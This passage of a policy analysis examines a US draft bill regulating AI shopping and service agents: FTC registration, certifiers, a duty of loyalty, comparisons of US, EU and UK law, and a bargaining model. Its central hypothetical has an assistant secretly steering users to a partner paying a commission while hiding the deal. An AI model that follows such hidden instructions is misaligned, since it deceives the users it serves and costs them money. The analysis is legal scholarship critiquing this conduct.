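### Registration and certifiers

An operator would have to register with the FTC before its agent could use a platform's interface. The FTC could accept the operator's own statement that it complies, and the FTC or a certifier would evaluate the registration within 180 days. So an agent could apparently handle users' accounts for almost six months before anyone outside the company examined it. The definition of an operator includes people who run an agent only for themselves, so a hobbyist with a home-made shopping assistant would also have to register.

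The FTC could recognise independent certification bodies, which would publish standards at least as strict as the draft's duties and assess agents periodically. A certified agent would be presumed to comply, and anyone alleging otherwise would have to rebut that presumption.

The draft excludes a certifier that a single operator or large platform owns or controls, or that earns most of its revenue from one of them. A certifier would pass this test even if all of its revenue came from three companies it assesses, in shares of 40%, 30% and 30%. On Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale, it would score 2 out of 3 for who controls the auditor. The presumption of compliance makes this weakness more serious, since a certificate from a lenient certifier would also protect an operator in a later dispute.

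The FTC would enforce the act as it enforces its existing rules against unfair or deceptive practices. When setting a fine, it would count each affected user as a separate violation, so a $1 commission taken from 100,000 users could lead to a large penalty. The draft lets users complain to the FTC but does not let them sue under the act themselves.

### A secret preference for a partner

Suppose a user asks an assistant to find a translation service for under $5. Two services are equally accurate and fast. Clausewright, the invented agency from earlier, charges $4.50 and its rival charges $3.00. Under a partnership, Clausewright pays the assistant's operator $1 per order. The operator uses the system prompt to instruct the assistant to choose Clausewright and not to mention the partnership. The user gets a good translation within the price limit but pays $1.50 more than necessary.

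| Rules | The preference is secret | The operator clearly discloses it |
|---|---|---|
| US agency law | Breach, if the operator is legally the user's agent | Allowed if the user gives informed consent |
| AI AGENT Act (June draft) | Probably a breach, if the act covers the assistant | Probably still a breach if the assistant makes the choice |
| US advertising rules | Probably deceptive | Generally allowed |
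| EU consumer law | Banned as hidden paid ranking, or probably a misleading omission | Generally allowed |
| UK consumer law | Probably a misleading omission | Generally allowed |

Under agency law, a human broker who did this would have to hand over the $1 and could owe the user the $1.50 as well. The operator may deny in its terms of service that it is anyone's agent. American courts look at the actual relationship rather than the label, but Cheong and colleagues doubt that most AI agents meet the legal test. The user would also have to prove that the secret instruction existed, and nobody would sue over $1.50 alone.

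The AI AGENT Act would avoid the argument about who counts as an agent in law by attaching the duties directly to the software. However, it covers only software that the user has authorised to deal with a large online platform. If the assistant found both services through a platform with more than 50 million US customers, the duty of loyalty would probably apply. If it called two small services directly, the same secret instruction might fall outside the act.

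The phrase about benefiting "the custodial user agent" is also hard to apply, because the $1 goes to a company and a program can't profit from it. A court would probably read the phrase to include the operator, because the duty would otherwise mean very little. The FTC could also rely on the user's reasonable expectations, since a user who asks for a translation under $5 doesn't expect the assistant to ignore an equally good one for $3.

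The draft holds an operator responsible for a "pattern or practice" of violations by its agent. This would protect a company whose assistant made one odd choice, but not the operator here, because the system prompt applies to every user who asks for a translation.

**US advertising rules.** The FTC Act already prohibits deceptive practices, and the FTC expects companies to disclose payments that could affect how much weight people give a recommendation. In 2013 its staff told search engines to make paid results easy to distinguish from unpaid ones. The instruction to hide the partnership would probably count as deceptive under these rules. But the rules don't require an assistant to find the cheapest service, and an operator that disclosed the $1 could keep steering users to Clausewright.

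The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans traders from providing search results without clearly disclosing payments for a higher ranking. It defines ranking as the prominence a trader gives to products, whatever technology the trader uses, so a spoken or written recommendation may count. An operator could argue that one recommendation isn't a list of search results, but it would still face the general ban on leaving out information that consumers need for an informed decision. If the operator owned Clausewright and received no separate payment, the general ban would probably matter more than the rule on paid ranking.

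The UK's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 contains a similar ban on misleading omissions. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can itself decide that a company has broken this law and fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. The CMA issued guidance in March 2026, but guidance explains existing duties and can't create a general duty of loyalty. A UK operator could therefore prefer Clausewright if it disclosed the preference clearly enough and in time.

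The secret instruction is already risky for operators in all three places. The duty of loyalty makes the most difference once the operator has disclosed the fee. In the book experiments, the chatbots kept most of their influence despite a label and a warning, so a rule that only requires disclosure would probably leave many users paying $4.50. A duty that users can't waive would require the operator to change the recommendation, or at least to show both services and let the user choose.

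The draft could hurt some useful arrangements, such as Shopify's commissions, which can help pay for a free assistant and which a user might happily accept. It wouldn't ban all commissions, because an assistant could still earn one on the service that was best for the user. But the operator would have to be able to show that the service was the best, which is difficult for translations.

### How far the duty should reach

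Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI argues for a duty of loyalty in higher-stakes uses. In its summary of the bill, the Office of Sen. Mark Warner (2026) similarly writes that an agent with access to a user's email, shopping accounts and credit cards must behave in a "fiduciary-like manner", as a trustee or lawyer would. Limiting the duty to higher-stakes uses makes sense because if every song recommendation could lead to a complaint about loyalty, operators would spend money on lawyers and records that would do little for users.

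Deciding which uses have high stakes is difficult. A $4.50 translation that gets an indemnity clause wrong could cost the user thousands of dollars, and the operator may not know whether the document is a school exercise or a contract for a house. A rule based on what the agent can do, such as spend money or read private documents, would be easier to apply than one based on how important each request is.

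Mark Riedl and Deven Desai argue in *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) that computer scientists have thought a lot about making agents do what their principals want, but too little about loyalty and disclosure. An agent with secret instructions can do what its user asks and still be disloyal. The assistant that picks Clausewright finds a good translation under $5, as requested, so it would pass a test that checked only whether it followed the user's instructions.

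Agency law allows an agent to serve several principals if they all consent. In some US states, for example, one estate agent can represent both the buyer and the seller of a house. This weakens the objection that agency law assumes a single principal, while an AI agent has several. But a user's consent means little if they don't know who the other principals are or what they have asked for.

The draft partly avoids this objection because its duty of loyalty mostly prohibits actions. An assistant that followed its developer's safety rules probably wouldn't breach the duty, but one that followed an operator's rule to favour partners would. The draft is less helpful when a marketplace's own agent represents both the buyer and the seller, because a lower price benefits the buyer at the seller's expense.

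Others argue that existing law and competition are enough. Consumer law already covers secret payments, as the comparison above shows. An operator known for bad recommendations would lose users, and a new registration system could burden small companies more than large ones, which already employ compliance staff. The Ninth Circuit's ruling shows that courts can adapt old laws to AI agents without waiting for Congress.

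The argument from competition is weaker when users can't see the problem. Someone who gets a good translation for $4.50 has no reason to switch assistants if they never learn about the $3 service. A competitor could advertise that it takes no commissions, but users would have to trust that claim. Competition between assistants also depends on platforms letting them in. If Amazon can exclude Comet and Muse, a customer who distrusts Amazon's own recommendations has fewer alternatives.

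This is an argument for the bill's right of access, even for people who think the duty of loyalty is unnecessary. But without that duty, users who avoided the platform's paid placements would depend on an operator that could sell placements too.

### The regulator

PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Let Consumers Bring Their Own AI Agents to Amazon* describes Rutgers law professor Ellen Goodman's analysis of the draft. She calls it the first federal draft bill aimed directly at the power of AI agents, but doubts that the plan is feasible and that the regulator would be independent enough to run it.

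The timetable partly supports the doubt about feasibility. Within 180 days of the act's passage, the FTC would have to write rules for verifying agents' requests and withdrawing permission. In the same period, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology would have to identify or develop technical standards for shopping, banking, messaging, social media and AI services. Full regulations would be due within a year, and the act would take effect then even if they were late. So agents could have a right of access before anyone had settled how a platform should check who had sent them.

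The FTC would also have to judge highly technical cases. When Amazon refused an agent on security grounds, the FTC could overrule the refusal only if it was arbitrary or not supported by the information Amazon had submitted. Amazon knows its own systems much better than the FTC does, so it could probably produce a plausible reason for many refusals. A small operator that challenged a refusal might run out of money before it won.

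The FTC's independence matters because the agency could remove an operator from the register, and large platforms could then deny that operator's agents access. In March 2025, President Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners. An FTC under political control could treat an assistant whose answers displeased the government more strictly than its competitors. The draft limits this somewhat by allowing removal only for a breach of the duties, but "reasonable expectations" is vague enough that a hostile regulator could use it to justify a removal.

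Certifiers could take over some of the work and make the system less dependent on one agency. They wouldn't remove the political risk, because the FTC decides which certifiers to recognise. A private right to sue would give users another route if the FTC didn't act, but it would also lead to more lawsuits over small sums.

### Bargaining between platforms and agents

*Delegation Rights*, an economic model from June 2026, treats certification as a safety measure that also changes bargaining power and investment. A simple example from standard bargaining theory shows how this can happen. Its numbers are invented and don't come from the model.

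Suppose a platform earns $6 from a purchase when the user shops alone. If an outside agent helps, the platform and the agent's operator can earn $10 between them, because the user finds a better product and is willing to pay for the help. The operator has to spend $3 per purchase developing the agent before it negotiates with the platform. The two then split any gain from an agreement equally.

If the platform may refuse the agent, it can always do so and keep its $6. An agreement adds $4, which the two sides split equally. The operator has already spent $3 on building the agent, so with a $2 share it loses $1. Because it can foresee this loss, it never builds the agent, even though the agent would have added $4 of value for $3. Economists call this a hold-up problem.

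Now suppose that a certified agent has a right of access, on terms that leave each side with $5.

| Situation | Platform earns | Operator earns after its costs |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody builds an agent | $6.00 | $0 |
| The platform may refuse the agent | $8.00 | −$1.00 |
| Certified agents have access, and certification is free | $5.00 | $2.00 |
| Certified agents have access, and certification costs $2.50 per purchase | $5.00 | −$0.50 |

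With free certification, the operator builds the agent, and the two companies together earn $7 instead of $6. The platform earns $1 less than if nobody had built an agent. It may therefore invest less in reviews, search and delivery, which agents and their users also need. If certification costs $2.50 per purchase, the operator again doesn't build the agent. A certifier's price and strictness can thus determine who enters the market, even if the certifier cares only about safety.

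The example leaves out the harm a bad agent can do. If certification prevented $3 of fraud per purchase, a cost of $2.50 would be worth paying, but someone other than the operator might have to pay part of it. The example also assumes that the user can't go to another shop. If users would rather change shops than give up their agents, a platform that refuses the agents loses customers, and the operator can get good terms without a legal right. This seems more likely for a small online shop than for Amazon.

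Under Warner's draft, certification is optional and operators get access by registering. A certificate would therefore affect bargaining less than in the example, unless platforms began to require one as part of their security standards. The draft lets platforms set such standards only to the extent reasonably necessary to address a threat, so the FTC would have to decide whether requiring an expensive certificate protected users or kept competing agents out.
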